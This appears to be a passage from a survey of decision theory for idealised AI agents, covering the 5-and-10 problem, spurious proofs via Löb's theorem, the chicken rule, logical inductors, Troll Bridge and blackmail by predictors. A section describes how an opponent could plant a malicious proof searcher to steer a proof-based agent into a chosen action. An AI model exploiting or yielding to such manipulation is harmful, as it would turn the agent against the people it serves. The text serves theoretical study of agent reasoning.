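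A forum post, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, gives a minimal version of the loop. An agent can drink coffee, which has utility 1, or kill itself, which has utility −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink coffee. The rule guarantees that if "I will kill myself" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem the sentence is therefore provable, so the agent kills itself regardless of the utilities. The agent with the two bills follows a similar rule, but its code looks like a comparison of payoffs.

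Thinking for longer doesn't help either agent, since a longer search only makes it more likely to find the proof. Experience doesn't correct the mistake about the $10 bill either, because the agent never takes the bill.

### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in this example, because their agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both actions yield and then take the better one. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the natural proof involves little more than reading U's code. But the natural proof gets longer as the world gets harder to predict, and the spurious proof doesn't have to, so the agent could find the spurious one first.

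*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows how this could happen by accident. Suppose the world does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof that the ten is better has to follow this calculation to the end, but the spurious proof can skip it because its claim about the ten is vacuously true. An agent designed to start with the actions likely to have short proofs might therefore take the five. If the calculation led to a payout of nothing instead of $10, the same agent might correctly take the five, but still because of a spurious proof.

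In Slepnev's main example, a separate program searches for a proof that some action is best and gives it to the agent, which checks the proof before acting on it. The program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. In fact, any other action would yield 10. But if this statement has a proof, the program finds it, the agent takes action 1, and the statement becomes true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. The agent finds no error in the proof, takes action 1, and gets $5 instead of $10. Slepnev concludes that it is not enough for an agent's "mathematical intuition" to supply only valid arguments, because a valid argument can lead the agent to any action.

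*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when one class of agents fails. These agents have an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given sentence has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Its choice depends only on the true payoff of each action and on the payoff it checks first for each. Suppose it checks 5 first for the five-dollar bill. It then takes the five if it checks 0 first for the ten-dollar bill, and the ten if it checks 10 first.

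The agent goes wrong in the first case because it knows its own search order. It can prove that if "taking the ten yields 0" has a proof, it will record 0 for the ten. Without knowing the order, the agent could not infer from the existence of a proof that it will act on that proof, and Löb's theorem would not apply. The order also explains why the agent can't use a mirror image of the argument to prove that it takes the ten. If both arguments worked, arithmetic would be inconsistent.

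The problem also requires an agent that compares its options. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein contrasts maximisers with satisficers, which accept any action that they can prove good enough. A satisficer that wants at least $7 acts only on a proof that if it takes the action, it will get at least $7. Because it does take the action, the implication can't be vacuous, and it gets at least $7. A maximiser also relies on claims about actions it will not take, which can be vacuously true.

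Few realistic agents could prove that an action is the best available, but the problem also arises for agents that don't need such a proof. Fallenstein finds it in the "meliorizer", which has a fallback action and chooses another only if it can prove that the other is better. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has this design, with taking the ten as its fallback.

### Proof-based UDT and the program that always outputs Low

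Soares and Fallenstein give an algorithm for updateless decision theory that searches for proofs in a safer order. It takes as input descriptions of the environment E and the agent's program A. It also has a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a set of policies.

1. It starts with the best outcome, o.
2. For each policy π in turn, it checks whether Peano arithmetic proves "A = π → E = o". If so, it returns π.
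3. If no policy passes, it moves to the next outcome on the list and repeats step 2.
4. If it reaches the end of the list without success, it returns the first policy in alphabetical order.

The algorithm needs an oracle, so nobody could run it. Soares and Fallenstein mean it as a definition of the best policy. Its attraction is that nobody has to locate the agent in the environment first. The diagrams used for FDT need someone to work out which parts of the world depend on the agent's decision. Here, if the environment contains a second copy of the agent or a predictor who runs its code, a proof about what follows from "A = π" can take the copy into account, even if it is in another programming language. (Soares and Fallenstein also apply the algorithm to a blackmailer, a case for later.)

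Faced with the two bills, the algorithm takes the ten. It starts with the outcome of getting $10, and U's code is enough to prove that taking the ten leads to that outcome. A proof that taking the five leads to $10 would have to be spurious, so arithmetic would also prove that the agent does not take the five. If the agent then took the five because of the spurious proof, arithmetic would have proved a falsehood.

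So it matters whether a spurious counterfactual makes an action look worse or better than it is. If it makes the action look worse, the agent avoids the action and the claim remains vacuously true. If it makes the action look better than every alternative, the agent takes the action, and the claim is no longer vacuous. By starting from the best outcome, Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm avoids the first kind of mistake, and the second kind would defeat itself. LessWrong's entry describes the second kind as the "heavy ghost problem". An agent reasons that it will never choose $5, so that "I choose $5" is false and implies any payoff one likes, and therefore it chooses $5. Whether a particular program does this depends on what it can deduce about itself. (The safer search order has costs of its own, as a case called Troll Bridge brings out.)

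The protection disappears when the algorithm assesses some other program. Soares and Fallenstein consider three policies, High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always outputs Low. Arithmetic proves that this program does not output Med, so it also proves "A = Med → E = 3", meaning that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it wrongly names Med as the best policy available to the program. Because the program outputs Low whatever the algorithm returns, this mistake creates no contradiction that would rule out the spurious proof.

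Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it means anything to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent too. A wrong verdict about the program matters, though one could argue that neither the program nor the rock has a decision to make. People often judge that somebody else should have chosen differently, even when they know exactly why that person chose as they did. A definition of the best policy ought to make sense of such judgments, and this one does so only for an agent that is running the definition itself.

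### Whether "if" can stand in for "would"

On one diagnosis, the mistake is to use a material implication when the agent needs to know what *would* happen. Benson-Tilsen points out that "A = 10 → U = 0" can be true by accident, without reflecting any relationship between the world and agents that take the ten.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes another such accident. If the agent takes action 1, it gets 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. If it takes any other action, it gets 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10. So if the agent does take action 1, Peano arithmetic has proved that action 1 yields 10. It can also verify that the agent takes action 1, so it proves that the agent gets 10, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's,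 only an inconsistent system can do that. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the agent gets 0. Hardly anyone would conclude that taking action 1 would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent, and the post argues that we should trust this intuition.

Probabilities raise a similar difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take the five assigns zero probability to taking the ten, so calculating the expected payoff conditional on taking the ten requires dividing zero by zero. A little doubt makes the figure well defined, but it may still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning and will do other harmful things. The right path therefore looks terrible, even if it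 is better for a working agent.

Causal decision theorists already distinguish between what is likely given an act and what would result from it. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow writes the value of an act as the product of three things: the agent's probabilities for the ways the world might be, a function giving what would result from the act in each of them, and the desirability of each result. An agent may be certain that she will take the five-dollar bill, but it is still true that if she were to take the ten, she would have $10. The ten is therefore worth 10 and the five is worth 5, however sure she is of her choice.

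One of Gallow's cases is very close to the 5-and-10 problem, though Gallow doesn't discuss programs that search for proofs. You can have $1 or $100, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow's advice is to take the $100 anyway, because the prophecy changes neither what you want nor what each choice would bring. If you do take the $1, you may have known that you would, but it was not inevitable. Had you deliberated properly, you would have taken the $100 and never had this knowledge, so you should not assume while deliberating that you will take the $1. The agent that searches for proofs makes this mistake when it values the ten dollars on the basis that it will not take them.

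This diagnosis seems right, but a programmer still wouldn't know what to write. Gallow's chooser could have taken the $100, but if a program with fixed code and a fixed input returns 5, it is logically impossible for it to return 10. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that the agent needs "counterlogicals", claims about what would be true if something logically impossible happened, and that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover these.

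In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's earlier post *Decision Theory* (2018), a user called Shmi argues that an agent who knows it will take the ten has no alternative left to weigh. Shmi says that anyone who took the five would be a slightly different agent, so we should reason about that agent instead. Garrabrant agrees and asks how to do that. Vladimir Nesov replies that an agent examining its own code doesn't know in advance what it will find, so it needs a response to every possible finding, including those that turn out to be impossible. Shmi answers that an agent whose findings are wrong just needs a better tool for analysing code.

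Demski points out in the same discussion that people have absurd thoughts about their alternatives too. Somebody who is sure to take the $10 might conclude that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her belief is harmless because it only discourages her from taking the worse option, whereas the program's equally absurd belief is about the better one. Demski and Garrabrant study the case because people avoid this mistake and nobody can yet explain how in terms precise enough to program. They don't expect intelligent machines to fail at a choice this simple.

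Shmi's proposal works for the two bills. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could imagine other programs in its place and prove what the world would pay each one. This gives the right answers because the world responds only to a program's output. People solve such puzzles in much the same way, by picturing the world with the agent left out and trying different agents in its place.

But someone must still decide where the gap is. In Newcomb's problem, a theory that recommends one box has to replace both the agent's program and the predictor's copy of it, and if the predictor has only a rough model, the theory has to say how much of that model changes. Proof search was attractive because it could find exact copies without help, but it finds them by reasoning from "A = π", which can also produce spurious counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein think that UDT needs a better account of logical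 counterfactuals, though they are not certain that a satisfactory one exists.

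## Troll Bridge and the attempts to repair the 5-and-10 problem

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent takes $5 over $10 because it can prove that it won't take the $10, which makes any claim about what would happen if it did vacuously true. Most repairs either prevent this proof or make the agent occasionally take the $10. They work in this problem, but in a harder case called Troll Bridge, they can leave an agent certain that a harmless act would be disastrous.

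### Doing whatever one has proved one won't do

Vladimir Nesov's repair, as Benson-Tilsen describes it, adds a step before the agent compares payoffs. The agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. This step is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose arithmetic proved the spurious claim that taking the ten yields nothing. It also proves from the world's code that taking the ten yields 10. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take the ten, so arithmetic would prove that too. The agent would find this proof and respond by taking the ten, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent compares the real payoffs.

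A drawback of this rule is that the agent can never prove in advance what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds it unattractive for an agent to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and doubts that an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilistic reasoning. The obvious version is to take any action to which the agent assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a number above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

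Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm searches from the best outcome down. It has no explicit rule that the agent must take any action it proves it won't take, but Benson-Tilsen shows that it works for the same reason as an algorithm with that rule. Any proof that the agent won't take some action would lead it to take an action it had proved it wouldn't take.

Benson-Tilsen also proves that, for agents that know their own search order, no other order guarantees the best result. If the agent checks a low payoff first for one action, it can end up rejecting that action for a mediocre alternative. The agent that checks 0 first for the ten-dollar bill and 5 first for the five would still take the five if the ten were replaced with $1,000.

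Both repairs assume an oracle that identifies which sentences have proofs, although versions of the chicken rule exist for agents with limited search. Both also need the payoffs to be provable. If the world involves chance or is too complicated to analyse, the agent may find no useful proofs.

### Logical inductors and acts never taken

An agent that can't prove what will happen could still estimate it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The statements include unsolved conjectures, the outputs of long calculations and claims about the algorithm's own probabilities. Any algorithm that meets the paper's standard is called a logical inductor.

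Logical induction works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders that bet badly lose their money and their influence on the prices. An agent can use the prices to estimate its payoff given each act, then take the act with the higher estimate.

This agent can still take the five every time, as Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get 5 if the agent takes the five, and less than 5 if the agent takes the ten. Other traders are too poor to move the prices, so the agent takes the five. The first bet was accurate, and the second is void because the agent didn't take the ten, so the trader gets that stake back. It can make the same bets in the next round, and the market never corrects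 the false one.

The rich trader is a worst case. In this example, a logical inductor that gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved would get the answer right, since the payoff of taking the ten is easy to prove. But the agent was supposed to need estimates only where it can't find proofs, and there its only evidence about an act comes from taking it. Keeping the market's probability for each act above some minimum, as one reader suggested, doesn't help because a conditional bet loses money only when the agent actually takes the act.

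### Random exploration

The agent could therefore take each act at random with a small probability ε. It would occasionally take the ten and receive $10, so the trader betting against the ten would lose money. Garrabrant confirms that such an agent eventually takes the ten in all but a small share of rounds.

An agent that explores by trying every action will eventually try a catastrophic one. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) adds that the consequences of a rare act are hard to estimate, because estimating them means dividing by the act's small probability, which magnifies any error in the numerator. If the act has probability 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimate.

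A deeper problem is that an act taken at random may have different consequences from the same act taken on purpose, especially when someone is predicting the agent. Garrabrant considers an agent that gets the value of the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so neither knows when the agent will explore.

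Say the bonus is $100 times the predicted probability p that the agent takes the five. Taking the five then yields 5 + 100p dollars, and taking the ten yields 10 + 100p. Exploring doesn't change p, so the agent learns that the ten is always worth $5 more. It nearly always takes the ten and gets little more than $10, whereas an agent that predictably took the five would get $105. In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it, the agent similarly learns that it does better when it randomly defects. It then starts defecting deliberately, and the opponent learns to expect this.

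Garrabrant's other obstacle is about choosing policies. Suppose the agent knows a secret bit that a powerful predictor doesn't know. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor expects it would have taken the five on 0. The best policy is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1. But the agent takes the ten either way, because on 0 the large reward isn't available, and on 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. An updateless agent would go back to its prior and choose a policy for both cases. A logical inductor has no such prior to go back to, so even an agent that estimated every payoff correctly would not yet be choosing policies.

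### The troll's rule

In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, a traveller can cross a bridge or take a worse path through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the traveller crosses it "for a dumb reason". The underlying example is the one from the last section in which an agent's payoff depends on whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

For an agent that relies on proofs, the dumb reason is inconsistent logic:

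| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and arithmetic is consistent | 10 |
| The agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent | −10 |
| The agent stays off the bridge | 0 |

The agent looks for proofs of what each action yields and takes the action with the highest provable utility. It stays off the bridge if there is a tie. This kind of agent handles the 5-and-10 problem correctly.

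Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Arithmetic can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that B has a proof, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing yields 10, since staying off the bridge safely yields 0. So there is a proof of that too.
3. Crossing can't yield both −10 and 10, so arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross.
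4. But arithmetic can also check that the agent has a proof that crossing yields 10, and that the agent crosses when it has such a proof. So arithmetic proves that the agent crosses.
5. Arithmetic is then inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if B has a proof, then the agent gets −10 if it crosses. In other words, if B is provable, B is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves B.

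The agent finds this proof and stays put. It makes the same choice if it searches from the best outcome down, because it finds no proof that crossing yields 10, moves on to the next outcome, 0, and finds a proof that staying put yields it. If arithmetic is consistent, the bridge would have held had the agent crossed.

A critic objected that the proof depends on details of the agent's code, such as its default action. Demski answered that whether an agent reasons sensibly shouldn't depend on its default action, and that the troll's rule can be changed to suit a different agent.

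### Error or due caution

Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs. By Gödel's theorem it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, which makes it certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

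*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the mistake in the inference from "the agent crosses" to "the agent found a proof". The proof search causes the act, so this inference runs from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but Pearl's "do" operator rules it out. Preferring short proofs doesn't prevent the mistake, because if the agent's search has a length limit, the proof that crossing is disastrous can be short while any proof that it is safe is too long to find.

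Demski compares the agent to a follower of EDT who refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news about her health. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent. One commenter thought this was perfectly sane, since the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it had better not cross.

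In reply, Demski describes a chess player who could sacrifice her queen and force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that mostly poor players put their queens in danger, that a poor player would misplay the next moves, and that she should therefore keep her queen. Demski concedes that such reasoning can be sensible for someone whose skill varies from day to day, since she has reason to distrust moves that tempt her on bad days. The reasoning fails when it is circular, with the player judging the move foolish only because she expects to play badly afterwards, and expecting that only because she judges the move foolish.

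Demski is willing to accept that the proof might not be circular in this way for an agent that needs proofs, since that agent has an independent reason to stay off a bridge it can't prove safe. An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't have that reason, but it also refuses to cross.

This second agent gives probability zero to anything disprovable in arithmetic. If crossing has probability zero, the agent crosses, which is the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent crosses and it is provable that crossing yields −10. The agent can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, so it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent becomes certain of it.

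The size of the loss makes no difference to the agent's decision. If the agent would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, crossing would be worthwhile unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that the bridge would blow up. It still refuses, because its estimate of the risk never enters the calculation. This looks like a plain error, and it is the best evidence that something is wrong with how the agent works out what would happen if it crossed.

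Random exploration doesn't solve the problem. Demski treats it as similar to the chicken rule, since both make an agent take actions it otherwise wouldn't, and the troll can count exploring as another dumb reason to cross. If crossing provably yields −10, the agent crosses only when it explores or applies the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so the argument still works. Demski claims that an agent using a logical inductor might even cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. The post omits the derivation, and some readers doubted that the argument works for an agent that is uncertain about logic.

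By contrast, a simple learning program that never reasons about proofs will cross if it initially expects the crossing to go well, and after getting 10 it will keep crossing. It can fail if its initial expectations are low and the troll blows up the bridge every time it experiments with crossing, but avoiding the bridge is reasonable after that experience.

### Whether an opponent could plant the proof

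Spurious proofs would matter more if an opponent could use them to control the agent. In early discussions of proof-based agents on LessWrong, one participant speculated that an opponent might write its own source code so that an agent reading it would quickly find a proof of "if I do anything but a, I lose 1,000". Others doubted it. An agent that checks all proofs up to some length gives the opponent no obvious way to do this, but an agent that searches the most promising lines first, as chess programs do, might be misled.

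In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev then showed that an opponent can deceive the agent from the last section that acts on proofs supplied by a separate program, by making that program malicious. The opponent can't write out the proof directly, because the proof has to describe how the agent responds to that same proof, and a text can't contain a full copy of itself plus anything more. But the opponent can supply a program that searches for the proof, and the proof can refer to that program.

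Slepnev notes in a comment under *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* that the attack takes exponential time because the program goes through all proofs in order, and asks whether a program could build the proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem. If one could, a planted proof would be easier to use than a threat. A threatener has to convince the target that he would do the damage, but a planted proof works even if nobody is willing or able to do it, since the claim about what would happen if the target refused is true only because the target doesn't refuse.

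The chicken rule protects an agent that applies it before reading anyone else's proofs. Suppose a planted proof made refusing look worse than it is. Together with the correct proof about refusing, it would show that the agent won't refuse, and the rule would then make the agent refuse. So no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is sound. But an agent with little time has reason to accept proofs from others, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

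An agent with the chicken rule is still vulnerable to an opponent who behaves like the troll. In Demski's chess version, the opponent can read the agent's code and defeats a certain strategy only if the agent adopted it for a dumb reason. An agent that reasons soundly avoids the strategy anyway, without the opponent ever having to do anything. Demski doesn't consider such opponents a pressing danger and uses the case mainly to test theories of counterfactuals.

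### Ways across the bridge

One commenter proposed that the agent should notice when a line of thought is dangerous and stop, or return to its earlier beliefs. Demski replies that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. Returning to earlier beliefs is no safer. Suppose someone rewards a certain act and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realised this. An agent that realises it and then erases the thought no longer knows which act to choose, and is punished anyway.

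The 2018 post *Passing Troll Bridge* describes a logical inductor that seems to cross the bridge when given a carefully chosen set of initial traders. The result depends on one step that the post doesn't prove. The post calls the construction "horribly hacky" and says a true solution would probably not need exploration. Demski has a more general worry about agents that cross because their beliefs follow logic only loosely. He worries that making those beliefs more accurate would make the agents' decisions worse, and that no principle explains why the beliefs should stay loose in just this case.

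Probabilities have been more useful for the related problem of whether an agent can trust its later self to keep its goals and methods. Löb's theorem is also an obstacle there for agents that must prove their actions good. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility instead of relying on such proofs. These results do not resolve Troll Bridge.

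Another repair uses an idea from the last section. The agent imagines that it is replaced by a program that returns "ten" in this one situation and otherwise behaves as the agent does.

Critics reply that this repair is just CDT, since replacing the choice is the same as Pearl's "do" operator. It gives up the purpose of proof-based UDT, because it leaves any predictor's copy of the agent unchanged. The repair's inventor accepts that such an agent would defect against a program that cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own, but was only trying to get the simplest decisions right. The difficulty is that a repair has to block the inference from an act back to its causes in Troll Bridge, while still letting an agent that faces a predictor infer from its act what the predictor expected.

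In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski grants that CDT gets across the bridge easily. CDT here covers any theory that treats "what would happen if I crossed" as separate from "what is likely given that I cross", so it includes theories based on logical causes, such as FDT. Such an agent can have a proof that it will get −10 if it crosses and still expect crossing to turn out well. It would therefore cross for an ordinary reason even in the hypothetical case where it has that proof. The Troll Bridge argument fails at this step because it needs the proof to rule out crossing for an ordinary reason. Eisenstat at first presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. On this view, the agent doesn't need the one correct theory of counterfactuals, just as someone using probability doesn't need the one correct prior.

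Demski rejects the view in this permissive form, arguing that anyone can make a Dutch book against an agent whose two kinds of expectation differ, and Eisenstat came to agree. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they are sure to lose money. Demski proposes that the two expectations should agree in real situations but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. Suppose both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying put. Inside the Löbian argument, the supposed proof of disaster lowers the payoff the agent expects given that it crosses, but not the payoff it thinks crossing would bring about. The agent would still cross and the bridge would hold, so the argument fails and the two expectations never actually differ.

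The troll could respond by punishing any agent whose expectations differ even in an imagined case. Demski thinks this troll would just be punishing everyone who doesn't follow EDT, so refusing to cross would no longer seem foolish. Demski had not worked out how an agent could come to have matching expectations. He also says that none of the proposals deals with counterfactual mugging.

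## Blackmail by someone who can predict the target

In Troll Bridge and the 5-and-10 problem, agents do badly because they misjudge what would happen if they acted differently. An agent that makes no such mistake can still do badly when blackmailed by someone who can predict its response. Soares and Fallenstein devised two cases of this kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares later adapted one of them.

### A virus and a letter

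In counterfactual blackmail, the target is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty obtains its source code and can use it to predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, then activates unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. After releasing it, he sends the agent his demand, with proof that the virus is out.

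Suppose the agent follows CDT and the message has arrived. The agent can't undo the release, and paying costs $100 million while refusing costs $150 million, so it pays. An agent that follows EDT also takes the message as given, and the news that it had paid would be $50 million better than the news that it had refused, so it pays too. The researcher can work this out from the agent's code beforehand, so he releases the virus and collects the money. If the code had led the agent to refuse, he would not have released the virus.

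In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, mechanical blackmail, the threatened damage exceeds the demand by much more. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the target. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends her a letter when it starts, and after that he can't stop it himself. He predicts her perfectly, and he starts the program if and only if he expects her to pay on receiving the letter. A follower of CDT or EDT who receives the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. The blackmailer started the program because he predicted this.

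The blackmailer cannot stop the program after a refusal. If he could, he would do so to save himself $1,000,000, and the target could safely ignore him. By giving up control, he has made the kind of commitment Schelling described, so the threat is credible by the test of subgame perfection, and paying is her best reply.

Followers of CDT and EDT can foresee this, so before the blackmailer makes his forecast, each would pay up to the sum they would otherwise hand over ($1,000 in one case and $100 million in the other) for a binding commitment to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein add that someone who uses CDT to decide what sort of agent to send into counterfactual blackmail will choose one that refuses. CDT recommends paying only when the agent is already facing the threat.

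### Comparing outputs instead of acts

A follower of FDT who receives the letter asks what her decision procedure should return when its input is "letter". If it returns "pay", the blackmailer has predicted that she will pay, the program is running, and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", he has predicted that she will refuse, the program never started, and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and because the blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, he never sends the letter.

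Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she does respond to the letter in her hand, though she may seem to ignore it, because the letter determines which input she is choosing an output for. But when she imagines refusing, she doesn't treat the letter as fixed, because if her procedure returned "refuse" she would probably have seen something else.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a policy-choosing agent acts, in a sense, as though it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's forecast.

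Taken literally, that uncertainty would change a causal decision theorist's answer in only one of the two cases. Suppose, as in the similar defence of paying in counterfactual mugging, that the forecast is a detailed simulation. The agent thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, and she cares about the real agent's money. If she is the simulation, refusing saves $100 million, because the researcher won't release the virus. If she is real, refusing costs an extra $50 million. A follower of CDT should therefore refuse. But with the letter, refusing saves $1,000 if she is the simulation and costs an extra $999,000 if she is real, so she still pays. A follower of FDT refuses in both cases, because she never considers a forecast that differs from her choice.

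Some readers think the example fails if the predictor is perfect. A perfect predictor never sends the letter to a target who would refuse to pay, so nobody who holds the letter is free to refuse. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse*, one reader calls it a category error to ask whether the target should pay. On this view, she can only discover what kind of agent she is by watching what she does. Another reader argues that if she would refuse and the letter has come anyway, the forecast never depended on her.

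These comments show that "you have received the letter, and you refuse" describes an impossible event. But the blackmailer must still predict what the target would do with a letter before deciding whether to send one, and her reasoning about that situation determines his prediction even if it never arises. If the blackmailer is fallible, the event is possible, because he will occasionally threaten someone who refuses.

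### Proof-based UDT and the three outcomes

Soares and Fallenstein apply their proof-searching algorithm, which tries the best outcome first, to a blackmailed agent. The agent's policies are Pay and Refuse. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if the researcher doesn't release the virus, −100 if he does and the agent pays, and −150 if he does and the agent refuses. A stands for the agent's program and E for the environment, which includes the researcher and his copy of A.

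1. The algorithm starts with the outcome 0 and the policy Pay. If A returns Pay, so does the researcher's copy, he releases the virus, and the outcome is −100. So there is no proof of "A = Pay → E = 0", since the algorithm would act on it and make it false.
2. It keeps the outcome 0 and tries Refuse. If A returns Refuse, so does the copy, and the researcher doesn't release the virus. All of this follows from the code, so arithmetic proves "A = Refuse → E = 0".
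3. The algorithm returns Refuse, without ever considering −100 or −150.

The algorithm's answer depends on where E, the description of the environment, begins. If the virus had already been released in E, neither policy would lead to 0, so the algorithm would move on to −100, prove that paying leads to −100, and return Pay. It refuses only because E includes the researcher's decision and leaves out the agent's observation of the result.

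Soares and Fallenstein expect the algorithm to have trouble if others in the environment predict the agent's behaviour by searching for proofs about it. The algorithm also can't handle chance well, because it relies on proofs. If the researcher sometimes threatens refusers by mistake, the agent can't prove that refusing leads to 0, but it can still prove that paying leads to −100. It therefore pays, however rare his mistakes are. An agent has to weigh probabilities to respond sensibly to a blackmailer who makes mistakes.

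### How much error a refuser can tolerate

Let e be the probability that the blackmailer threatens a target who would refuse, and suppose that he always threatens one who would pay. A policy of paying then costs the demand, d. A policy of refusing costs the damage, D, with probability e, or eD on average. Refusing is the better policy if

eD < d, or equivalently e < d/D

Someone who takes the threat as given pays whenever d is less than D, but someone who chooses a policy pays only if d is less than eD, because she multiplies the damage by the chance that she will be threatened even if her policy is to refuse.

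In both cases the blackmailer gains d if the target pays and loses D if she refuses, so on average he profits from a threat only if the probability of payment is above D/(d + D).

| | Counterfactual blackmail | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, d | $100 million | $1,000 |
| Damage to each side, D | $150 million | $1,000,000 |
| Refusing is the better policy if e is below | 2/3 | 0.1% |
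| The threat is profitable if the probability of payment is above | 60% | 99.9% |

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting payment. Refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses. She refuses even when she is holding the letter, knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and is about to lose $1,000,000.

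They also claim that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, which doesn't fit their own arithmetic. At that rate, refusing would cost only $110 on average, so she should refuse even more readily than before. Paying is better only if the rate exceeds 0.1%. They may have meant 0.11%, which would make the average cost of refusing $1,100.

A blackmailer can also fail to threaten people who would have paid. If he misses a fraction m of them, paying costs (1 − m)d on average, and refusing is better if

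e / (1 − m) < d/D

The left-hand side compares how often he threatens refusers with how often he threatens payers. In counterfactual blackmail, refusing is the better policy if he threatens payers more than one and a half times as often as refusers, which takes only a modest ability to tell them apart. In mechanical blackmail, refusing is better only if he threatens payers more than a thousand times as often. If he picks his targets at random, the two rates are equal, and paying is the better policy whenever the demand is smaller than the damage, however rarely he makes threats.

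FDT agents therefore refuse blackmail less often than the examples with perfect predictors suggest. They refuse large demands from anyone with some ability to predict who will pay. But when the demand is tiny compared with the threatened damage, they refuse only if the blackmailer predicts extremely accurately, and few people can predict who will pay with an error rate below one in a thousand.

Refusers also protect other people. Suppose the blackmailer in the letter case has an error rate of 0.09% and threatens everyone he expects to pay. If a share r of all possible targets are refusers, then for each person he considers he makes an average of

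$1,000 × (1 − r) − $900 × r

This becomes negative once r exceeds about 53%. When refusers are that common, the blackmailer loses more from his rare mistakes than he gains from the payers, so he does better to give up blackmail altogether. A single target can't make him give up by refusing, but followers of FDT who reason alike would take into account that if one of them refuses, the others will too.

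None of this makes the loss any smaller for the refuser who does receive a letter. As Schwarz describes the argument for FDT, it measures the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good the pattern is for the agent. (Whether this justifies an act that the agent knows will cost her $999,000 more than the alternative is the question raised by Bomb.)

### An agent that may rewrite itself

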